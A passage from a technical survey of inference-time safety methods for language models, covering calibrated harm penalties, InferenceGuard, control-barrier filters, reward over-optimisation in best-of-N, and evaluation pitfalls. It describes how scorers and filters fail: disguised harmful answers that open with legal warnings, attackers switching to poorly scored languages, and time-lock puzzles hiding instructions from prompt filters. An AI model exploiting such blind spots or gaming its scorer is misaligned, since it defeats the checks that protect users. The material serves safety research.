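$$\pi_\mu(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda\,(r(x,y)-\mu\,c(x,y))}$$

This replaces a search over all possible distributions with a search for one number. A small increase in μ takes probability from the responses that cost more than the average for their prompt and gives it to those that cost less. Differentiating the average cost shows how fast it falls:

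$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[c]=-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The variance is calculated from the costs of the tilted responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Because a variance is never negative, increasing the weight on the cost can never raise the average cost.

A binary search can therefore find the right μ. In the locked-car example, the search might start at μ = 1, halfway between 0 and 2. The average cost there is −2.04, which is stricter than necessary, so the search continues in the lower half. Setting μ to 0.5 gives −1.21, which is still too strict, and 0.25 gives 0.08, which is above the limit. The search then tries 0.375 and reaches 0.45 after a few more steps. If the average cost is already within the limit at μ = 0, μ stays at zero.

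LARA estimates average cost from a sample because a real language model has too many possible responses to average over them all. Chittepu and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training data and had the base model write 20 responses to each. For each cost multiplier the search tries, LARA reweights these stored responses and recalculates the average cost without generating new ones.

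To guard against a mismatch between calibration prompts and real ones, the team recalculated the harm penalty weight on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes. Resampling measures how much the weight depends on which prompts happened to be in the calibration set, but it can't determine the right weight for a new kind of prompt.

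### Does the calibrated price keep to the limit?

The paper proves that the estimated weight on cost converges with enough data, but its error bound is far too loose to certify a real calibration. Suppose reward and cost both lie between −1 and 1, λ is 1 and the search stops at μ = 1. The part of the bound that comes from using only 20 responses per prompt is then about 345, although the quantity it bounds, an error in the average cost, cannot exceed 2.

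A direct test is more convincing. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the price for several limits and measured the average cost of best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost, d | Calibrated μ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

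Best-of-20 stayed within every cost limit that it could meet, usually by about 0.13, probably because the team chose a penalty weight on cost from the upper end of the estimated range. Developers can also use this weight to tell when a limit is too strict for the base model. Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.25 adds about 1 to the weight, and tightening it further to −4.5 adds nearly 16 more. At that point, the reward has almost no effect on which answer is selected.

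The limits are harder to interpret. The team used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for the other base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, because Llama already had a low average cost and Qwen needed a looser limit. The limits were therefore based on what each model could achieve rather than on an acceptable level of harm. The team also reports training its cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which lacks the extra term for safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Without that term, a cost of zero has no special meaning, and an average cost of −4 can't be converted into a share of harmful answers.

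### Why token-level guidance loses the guarantee

The calibration applies to complete responses sampled from the tilted distribution. Token-level methods only approximate that distribution, so the average cost of their responses can be quite different from the value the binary search calculated.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore call the calibrated cost weight a heuristic for token-level methods, and add that these methods already rely on the same approximation when they optimize for reward alone. A developer could run the token-level system at several weights and measure the cost at each, but would have to generate new responses every time. The proof that cost falls as the weight rises also doesn't cover token-level systems.

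Even best-of-N matches the theory only approximately, because it always returns the highest-scoring response, whereas the tilted distribution sometimes returns a lower-scoring one. The calibration chooses among 20 stored responses per prompt, so it describes a system with 20 to choose from, and the team advises against using fewer when answering users. The table above is a better reason to trust best-of-20 than the theory is.

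### LARA against fine-tuning

The experiment that ranked CD-Q above ARGS and PARGS also compared LARA with fine-tuning. It tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,024 prompts and Qwen-2.5-3B on 256. Both base models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Chittepu and colleagues applied LARA's score to best-of-20 and to the token-level methods, setting the penalty weight to zero, to its calibrated value and to a higher value (0, 0.6 and 2 for Llama). They also fine-tuned the models with Safe RLHF and with SafeDPO, a safety-aware version of DPO.

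A separate public reward model and cost model rated the answers. For Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated cost weight had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the guided methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With a cost weight of zero, its answers were very harmful, while a weight of 2 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. The token-level methods produced less harmful but also less helpful answers than the unguided model.

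Safe RLHF had the best overall balance between limiting harm and keeping answers useful. It also ranked first when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, although in those ratings the penalty for harm made little difference to best-of-20.

LARA doesn't update the base model's weights, but this saves less work than it might seem to. Developers still have to train a reward model and a cost model, as they do for Safe RLHF, and the base model generates 20 answers for every one that a user sees. The advantage is that developers can change the limit in minutes, whereas with Safe RLHF they would need another round of fine-tuning.

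### A new price at every token

LARA uses the same weight on harm for every prompt, while *SITAlign*, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), calculates a new one at each token. SITAlign maximises the expected helpfulness of the finished response, minus a penalty for KL divergence, while keeping the response's expected harmlessness above a threshold. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often look for a good enough result on most goals instead of the best result on all of them.

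The researchers first tested whether answers can be harmless enough without getting the highest possible harmlessness score. They had Zephyr-7B answer prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and scored each answer's harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising scores much further would have brought little benefit.

A binary search at every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates the dual objective, whose minimum gives the correct penalty weight μ, by a parabola around μ = 0 and solves for the parabola's lowest point. For the three locked-car answers, this approximation gives a weight of 0.51 for a limit of −1, slightly stricter than the correct 0.45. For a limit of −2, it gives 0.70 instead of about 0.94, and the resulting average cost of −1.74 breaks the limit. Such errors can grow when the limit is far from the average cost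 without a penalty, which is when a safety limit matters most.

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline's on PKU-SafeRLHF. SITAlign matched or beat the baseline on helpfulness 22.3% more often than multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This doesn't show that thresholds work better than weights, because SITAlign had to match or beat the baseline on harmlessness only half the time, and multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness. With a different weight, multi-objective decoding might also have been more helpful and less harmless.

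*Safety Game*, presented at ICML in 2026, treats the choice between safe but uninformative answers and helpful but risky ones as a two-player zero-sum game. The method uses a linear program to find the balance when the system answers. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it can be used with models available only through an interface that returns text. The paper's experiments are a proof of concept.

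### A limit on the average or on every answer

In the locked-car example, a weight of 0.45 on cost keeps the average cost at −1.01, just within the limit of −1. The system still gives break-in instructions 21% of the time. Those instructions have a cost of 3, but the locksmith answers and refusals bring the average down.

Now suppose that every answer must meet the cost limit of −1. The system can then never give the break-in instructions. If it otherwise follows the rewards, it recommends a locksmith 95% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, with an average reward of 2.86 and an average cost of −2.05. A cost weight of 1 gives almost the same average cost but a lower average reward of 2.66, and the system still gives the break-in instructions about once in 60 answers. However, it stays closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.66 instead of 0.91.

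A finite penalty can make an answer rarer, but it cannot rule out an answer that the base model might write. A limit on average harm suits harms that add up, such as a slightly rude tone, where many good answers can make up for a few bad ones. It is poorly suited to severe harms, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the expected cost can miss rare but serious failures.

Limiting the cost of each answer requires a more accurate cost model than limiting the average cost. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, but a limit on each answer lets a harmful one through whenever the model underestimates its cost by enough.

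### InferenceGuard's running budget

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents InferenceGuard, a system that aims to keep every response within a cost limit. It gives each response a safety budget, which was 10 in the experiments, and subtracts the cost of the text as the base model writes it. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, the information the system uses to make its next choice. If the first two blocks of text cost 3 and 5, the response has 2 left, so a third block that costs 4 would exceed the budget.

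While some budget remains, the system scores responses only by reward. Once the budget runs out, a large penalty replaces the reward. A fixed penalty weight instead lowers the score for any cost, even when a response is far below the limit. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues found that this made already safe answers too cautious and lowered their reward. The drawback of a running budget is that the scoring does not reward leaving any of it unused. In the experiments, the highest-cost responses used nearly all of their budget.

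InferenceGuard must estimate early whether a response is likely to exceed its cost budget. If the cost model can score unfinished text, InferenceGuard can use those scores directly. Otherwise it uses a critic, a value model with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the base model's internal states as input. One of the critic's two outputs, or heads, predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts the final reward. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues trained both heads on five responses from the base model to each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF. Because the two predictions are separate, a developer can change the size of the penalty without retraining the critic.

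A beam search then puts these predictions to use:

1. The base model writes N continuations of 32 tokens each, with N = 128 in the main tests.
2. The critic scores each one. A continuation gets its predicted reward if the critic gives it a better than even chance of staying within budget, and the penalty if not.
3. If no continuation looks safe, the base model tries again. This time it can't put a token in a position where that token appeared in a failed attempt.
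4. The search keeps the best quarter of the continuations and extends them, up to 128 tokens in total.

The search makes at most two attempts per block. If the second also fails to find a safe continuation, the search proceeds with the unsafe ones.

### Testing the phrase "almost surely safe"

InferenceGuard's objective leads to safety almost surely, meaning with probability one. Suppose that the penalty for exceeding the cost budget is infinite. If a system has any positive probability of exceeding the budget, its expected penalty is infinite. A system whose expected penalty is finite therefore stays within the budget with probability one.

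The theorem assumes that an optimal system with a finite expected penalty exists, so staying within budget must be possible for every prompt. It covers only that optimal system, not a search that usually finds good continuations. The software also has to use a finite penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the budget adds only 0.001 to the expected penalty, which a slightly better answer could outweigh. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge to the ideal ones as the penalty grows, but this result also applies only to optimal systems.

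InferenceGuard was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF with two base models, one without safety training (Alpaca-7B) and one with it (Beaver-7B-v3). The safety rate is the share of responses that stayed within budget. All the searches in the table used 128 candidates.

| System | Alpaca: reward | Safety rate | Seconds | Beaver: reward | Safety rate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.15 | 29.47% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
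| ARGS, guided by cost alone | 0.19 | 81.6% | 78 | 0.01 | 98.4% | 90 |
| Beam search, harm price of 5 | 6.58 | 50.19% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.35% | 64 |
| Beam search, running budget | 8.29 | 58.89% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.36% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | 88.14% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, with critic | 6.81 | 91.04% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

The 91.04% on Alpaca doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search isn't the optimal system. But about one response in eleven went over budget, which falls short of the title's claim. The 100% on Beaver is a strong result, though that model already stayed within budget three-quarters of the time. Even if the evaluation covered all 3,400 test prompts, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

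The running budget accounts for only a small part of the improvement on Alpaca. Replacing the harm penalty with the budget raised beam search's safety rate by about 9 points. Switching from there to InferenceGuard without a critic raised it by another 29, and adding the critic raised it by 3 more. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues attribute plain beam search's weakness to its inability to learn from earlier failures, which suggests that the second attempts caused most of the 29-point gain.

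The comparison with a harm penalty is also somewhat unfair, because the team set the penalty's weight by hand. With best-of-500 on Alpaca, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 raised the safety rate only from 52.17% to 54.01% and lowered the reward from 6.04 to 5.51. A higher weight would probably not have closed the gap, but nobody calibrated one as LARA does.

The best-of-500 results also show that average cost can be a misleading measure of safety. On Alpaca, the average cost was −1.27 with a harm penalty of 5. A running budget raised the average to 0.42, which is worse, but also gave a higher safety rate of 65.74%. The two measures seem to be on different scales, since the unguided model's average cost was only 1.33 while 70% of its responses exceeded a budget of 10. The comparison therefore illustrates the difference between the two kinds of limit but doesn't measure it exactly.

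"Safe" here means that the cost model's total for an answer was 10 or less. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the safety rates measure how well the search met its target, not how many answers a person would call harmless. Using a running total also favours short answers, because they have less text to add to it. ARGS benefited from this by stopping early, and the published examples of its answers are barely coherent. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks and leave open whether the guarantee would hold against them.

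### Filters from control theory

Engineers who build robots and aircraft have long used safety filters, which watch a controller's commands and override them only when they would lead to danger. Several groups have brought the idea to language models. A common tool is the control barrier function, a function b that is positive when a system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats a language model's hidden states as a moving point and requires

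$$\dot b \;\ge\; -\alpha\, b$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the point is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. In discrete steps with α = 0.2, a margin of 1 may shrink to 0.8 and then to 0.64, but it never reaches zero. BarrierSteer adjusts the hidden states during generation to satisfy this condition, and it can combine several such limits.

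Other filters act on different parts of the model. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes one that removes candidate words that would break a toxicity limit, much as value-filtered decoding does. Another steers the text with one extra token placed in front of it. For that design, researchers proved under mild technical assumptions that a toxicity classifier is a valid barrier function for almost every choice of the language model's weights. The result concerns the classifier's score, so toxic text can stay within the barrier if the classifier misjudges it.

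If a system can come very close to the edge of what is unsafe, a small error can cause trouble. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore design a filter that keeps the system a fixed distance from that edge. They prove that a system that starts outside this margin never enters it, provided the network and the classifier meet certain conditions. The proof treats the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as changing continuously over time. So far they have tested the filter only in simulations on a small transformer.

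Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply safety filters to agents, language models that take actions such as steering a car or buying goods. Their value function is not the V of guided decoding:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(z)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

Here z is the agent's current information, $s_t$ the state of the world at time t, and $\ell$ the distance from failure. If the best possible driving from now on keeps a car at least two metres from every obstacle, the value is 2. If a crash is unavoidable, the value is negative, even while the car is still far from the obstacle. V predicts how the base model would continue on average, whereas this value assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible. A filter built on it can wait to intervene until the agent's last chance to recover.

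The ReGuard filter is a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on outcomes in a simulator. It provides both a monitor, which predicts whether failure can still be avoided after a proposed action, and a fallback, which chooses a safer action if it can't. The fallback chooses its words by adding a multiple of the safety value to the base model's logits, as the exponential tilt does.

In a simulated driving task, ReGuard steered the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, while GPT-4o succeeded in 31.7%. Even a filter with direct access to the simulation's true state succeeded in only 85.2%. ReGuard's monitor was also overconfident, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its fallback couldn't recover.

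The team then used ReGuard to protect three other driving agents and compared it with a classifier, modelled on Llama Guard, that can only stop the agent. A chatbot can usually refuse without causing harm, but a car at speed needs an alternative action. The classifier had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before a crash, but the agents it protected reached their goal no more often than unprotected ones. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents.

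The evidence outside driving is more limited. In a shopping task, ReGuard kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, compared with five for the model it was trained from and seven for GPT-4o. When it gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, success rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but the researchers had told it the correct action, so it only had to phrase the advice persuasively.

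Training such a filter requires a simulator that detects what actually went wrong. A program can easily calculate the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, but not what a reader might do with a dangerous answer, so filters for ordinary text still depend on a learned model of harm.

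## When the score is wrong

Every learned scorer makes mistakes. Guided decoding selects answers by their scores, so answers that the scorer overrates appear more often in the guided output than in the base model's unguided output.

Suppose 79% of the base model's answers to the locked-car question are mediocre, 20% are good, and 1% open with a warning about the law and then explain how to break in. Legal warnings usually came with safe answers in the scorer's training data, so the scorer gives these disguised answers a score of 1, the good ones 0.8 and the mediocre ones 0. Best-of-N returns a disguised answer whenever the N candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. It returns a good answer with probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

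| N | Mediocre | Good | Disguised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 14 | 4% | 83% | 13% |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The average score keeps rising with N, but the share of good answers peaks at N = 14 and then falls. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the flaw, because the scorer puts only about 2% of random pairs in the wrong order.

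In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against one of the trained models, the gold model's score first rose and then fell. Later researchers have reused the design because it lets them measure the "true" quality of every answer.

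### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Best-of-N can return a given response only if it is among the N draws, so that response is at most N times as likely as under the base model. If the scorer's squared error averages ε² over the base model's responses, it can average up to Nε² over the selected ones, so the root-mean-square error can grow from ε to as much as ε√N. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for N = 16 and 0.5 for N = 100.

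Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to bound how far best-of-N falls short of a better system π*. Leaving out constants, and for N above a minimum size, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, and C measures how rarely the base model writes the answers that π* would give. If π* gives only the good locked-car answers, which make up a fifth of the base model's output, C is 5. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall does grow this fast. Even with the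 best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001.

Some errors never cause a decline, however. Suppose half the answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the scorer adds a random error independent of quality. The odds that a winner with score s is good are f(s − 1)/f(s), where f is the density of the errors. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, these odds are e^(s − 1/2). They rise with the winning score, so more candidates always help. For exponentially distributed errors with a mean of 1, the odds stay at e, and the share of good answers levels off at 73%. If very large errors are even more common, the odds approach 1 and the winner is no better than a random answer. *Whether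 or Where?* (2026) identifies the same three outcomes for bounded rewards with independent errors: continued improvement, levelling off and a return to the base model's average. The locked-car example ends far below that average because its scorer overrates only the harmful answers, so its errors aren't independent of quality.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* when they state that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. Suppose that one locked-car answer in 10,000 is excellent and scores higher than all the others, with the disguised answers making up the remaining 0.99%. The share of good or excellent answers then rises to 83%, falls below 6% near N = 450 and climbs to 95% by N = 30,000. Few systems could practically sample that many answers, so a single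 peak remains a reasonable working assumption.

### Stopping the search in time

The simplest remedy is to choose N well. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune does this with a set of responses that have both the scorer's rating and a trusted one, perhaps from a stronger but slower judge. It converts the scores to percentiles u, treats true quality as a function q(u) and finds the N at which the slope of expected quality is zero:

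$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

In the locked-car example, the solution is N = 14. HedgeTune can also tune the strength of soft best-of-N, which sometimes returns a lower-scoring candidate. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. Among the highest-scoring responses, a higher score meant lower true quality. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

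They also repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design with scorers of only 44 million parameters. The tuned methods kept the gold score at its peak in cases where it fell under best-of-N. When a scorer's ratings conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was to ignore the scorer.

*Whether or Where?* instead caps N separately for each combination of task, base model and reward model. On PPE, a benchmark for reward models, caps chosen on one part of the data improved results on the rest about as much as a rank-based version of soft best-of-N did. The errors at the top of the score range were mainly in code generation, so one cap for all tasks would have been wasteful.

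Both approaches need trusted ratings for the rare answers that score highest. To learn what best-of-256 will do, a developer has to check answers from roughly the top 0.4% of the base model's output. A few hundred random responses would contain only one or two such answers.

### Distrusting high scores

A pessimistic method lowers the influence of scores that may be wrong. Huang and colleagues' version, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each response's base probability by

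$$\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{r(x,y)-c}{\beta}\Big)$$

where β sets the degree of caution, and c is a number chosen so that the new probabilities add up to one. This weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the exponential tilt grows exponentially. No response can become more than about R_max/β times as likely as before, however many candidates the system draws.

With β = 0.1, the rule returns a good locked-car answer 93% of the time and a disguised one 7% of the time. An exponential tilt of strength λ = 10 over whole responses would return a disguised answer 27% of the time. Pessimism reduces the damage here but doesn't detect the flaw, and disguised answers are still seven times as common as in the base model's output.

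Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model on two sets of mathematics problems, with N = 8,192 for best-of-N.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
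| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH, so only the first row for GSM8K shows a clear advantage for pessimism. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the team used its best β but a very large fixed N for best-of-N. In practice, pessimism lets a developer who has set β add candidates with little risk of making the answers worse.

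Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this kind of regularisation penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike these, so the method uses the error to estimate how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

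They trained this network only on GSM8K prompts and used it with the OASST reward model to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
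| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In the last column, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked better than combining the two on both benchmarks that the network had not trained on. The experiment therefore shows that caution can make up for a very poor scorer, but gives less evidence of what caution adds to a good one.

These tests measure reasoning, and the method may work poorly for safety. The network learns what is typical from the base model's own responses. If that model often writes harmful answers, they count as typical and get no penalty, while an unusually worded refusal might get a large one.

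Block also co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). It measures success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a comparison answer, instead of by average true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that a properly tuned best-of-N is optimal by that measure under mild conditions, and that earlier remedies are not. But win rate counts a loss by a disastrous answer the same as a loss by a slightly clumsy one, so the result offers little reassurance where the concern is rare, severe harm. Tuning also still requires finding the right N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a flawed reward model.

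### Noise, bias and unfamiliar text

Random mistakes in the preference data do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a quarter of the recorded choices are flipped at random. A then wins 70% of the recorded comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a score difference of 0.85 instead of 2.20. The difference is too small, but A still ranks first, and more data will make the ranking more reliable.

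Collecting more data from the same annotators doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. If annotators choose the answer with a legal warning 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model learns to add about 0.4 points for the warning, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. Yu and colleagues cite known cases in which reward models favour certain formatting and surface patterns that have nothing to do with correctness. The 25% label noise in some of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments simulates disagreement between annotators, so it doesn't show how well the remedies work against a shared bias.

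Even a scorer trained on unbiased data can fail on prompts unlike those it learned from. The bound by Huang and colleagues depends on ε for each individual prompt, and a scorer with a small average error can still have a large error on a new topic. Most safety results for guided decoding show only that a method works on prompts similar to the scorer's training data. Chittepu and colleagues trained LARA's reward and cost models on BeaverTails and tested them on other prompts from BeaverTails. The InferenceGuard paper likewise takes its training and test prompts from a single dataset.

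Unfamiliar languages, dialects and styles are worth checking separately because an overall error rate can hide a scorer's failures on them. If a scorer misses 2% of harmful answers in English and 30% in another language that makes up a twentieth of the traffic, its overall miss rate is 3.4%. An attacker who notices can switch to that language. The scorer may also wrongly flag ordinary users' harmless slang as threatening if that slang was rare in its training data. Saffron-1 blocks unfamiliar tokens, but this can't improve the scorer's handling of questions in a language it processes poorly.

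### When the scorer is much weaker than the writer

A small scorer takes little compute to run, but it may misjudge a larger model's outputs. Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, best-of-N made answers worse with the smallest reward model and better with the other three. But a larger reward model isn't always better. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter reward model did far better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

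Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for hiding a message quickly so that it takes a long time to recover. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

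The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the language model.
- The filter's designers can query the model during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights and architecture when it is in use.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
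- The language model is one that the proof constructs for the purpose.

Two other versions cover slower filters, with any polynomial running time, but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys.

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it can read both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues prove that any language model has a counterpart whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof constructs both the counterpart and the standard of harm, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that standard directly. The result therefore concerns answers whose danger is hard to recognise, such as a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is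 easy to see.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Critics could reply that the theorems show only that some models defeat such filters, and that the models in the proofs are contrived. Ball and colleagues answer with a precedent from 2016, when an attacker used a seemingly artificial weakness in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. This precedent is a good reason not to promise safety against every possible model, but it doesn't show how well a filter works on a particular one.

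The theorems apply only partly to guided decoding. A small scorer that takes only text as input resembles the filters they describe, but a probe on the base model's hidden states does not. The proofs neither guarantee nor rule out that such a probe will succeed.

### When the judge shares the scorer's mistakes

A scorer's errors can also distort the experiment meant to reveal them. In the value-filtered decoding study by Einbinder and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the training responses and judged the results, and it was also one of the three base models.

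Suppose this judge detects most harmful answers but always misses one type. Of the base model's answers, 14% are harmful in ways the judge detects and 4% are harmful in the way it misses. The value model learns the same error, and filtering reduces the share of detectable harmful answers to 5% but raises the share of the missed type to 6%. Harmlessness therefore rises from 82% to 89%, but the judge's scores overstate the improvement, showing a rise from 86% to 95%.

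The shared judge matters less when comparing the filter with ARGS or controlled decoding, because all the methods used the same value model. The judge could still favour whichever method follows the scores most closely. Einbinder and colleagues also used a separate reward model, but only to rate overall quality, so it doesn't independently check safety. Their test with added noise doesn't either, because random errors are unlike a systematic error that the scorer and judge share.

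InferenceGuard's evaluation is more circular. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues scored the results with both the reward model and the cost model that guided the search. Selecting answers by a score and then reporting that score exaggerates the gain, even if the score has no systematic bias. For example, if each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scored of 128 answers will score about 3.7 above average. Its true quality will be only about 1.8 above average, so about half of the apparent gain is error.

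### LARA's two judges

Chittepu and colleagues evaluated best-of-20 with judges not used for guidance. Raising the penalty for harm from zero made the answers much safer according to the dedicated reward and cost models, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

To find out why, Chittepu and colleagues calculated the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and harm penalties. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the dedicated models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini's ratings tend to combine the two qualities into a single measure of overall quality. LARA gives up some helpfulness for harmlessness, so ratings that combine the two would change little. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the dedicated models for measuring this trade-off and GPT-4o-mini as an additional check on overall quality.

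Alternatively, part of LARA's gain may be specific to its scorers. LARA's reward and cost models were trained on comparisons from BeaverTails, and the group that released BeaverTails also released the dedicated judges. The scorers and judges may therefore have learned some of the same annotators' habits. In that case, penalizing harm more heavily would produce answers that this family of models rates as safer, even if other people or models would not.

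The correlations don't show which of these explanations is right. A low correlation shows that a judge separates the two qualities, not that it measures either one correctly, and nobody knows what the correlation would be for careful human readers. A correlation of 0.73 also leaves nearly half the variation in one rating unexplained by the other, so GPT-4o-mini was not just giving the same rating twice. Its harmlessness ratings improved at higher harm penalties for ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, but not for best-of-20. Merging the two qualities doesn't by itself explain that difference. Perhaps the token-level methods changed the answers more. People could settle the question by rating best-of-20 answers at the three harm penalties without knowing which penalty produced which answer.

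### What a sound evaluation would include

The judges should be trained on different data and by different developers than the scorer, and should not have been used to label its training examples or tune its settings. LARA's results show that two judges are better than one, because agreement between related models is easy to mistake for success. The evaluation should also include prompts from sources the scorer never trained on, and report error rates separately for each language and type of task. For methods that sample many candidates, it should report independent quality ratings at several values of N, the number of candidates, since a single value can't show whether quality rises or falls as N grows.

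People can check only a limited number of answers, so it matters which ones they read. In the locked-car example, 300 random answers from the base model would include about three disguised ones, compared with about 142 among 300 answers selected by best-of-64. Reviewers should therefore focus on the answers the guided system returns, especially those with the highest scores. Even if they find no harmful answers among 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

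Fixed lists of harmful prompts measure resistance only to attacks that someone has already thought of. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and looks for inputs that the scorer misjudges. Testers need to give such an attacker a realistic budget and let the attack change when the defence does.

Finally, a system that refuses everything would pass every test of harmlessness. An evaluation should therefore include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and count both refusals and needlessly altered answers. Testers should run these requests with the same guidance strength, threshold and N as the attacks. Otherwise a developer could report safety measured at a strict setting and helpfulness measured at a lenient one, a combination that users would not get.

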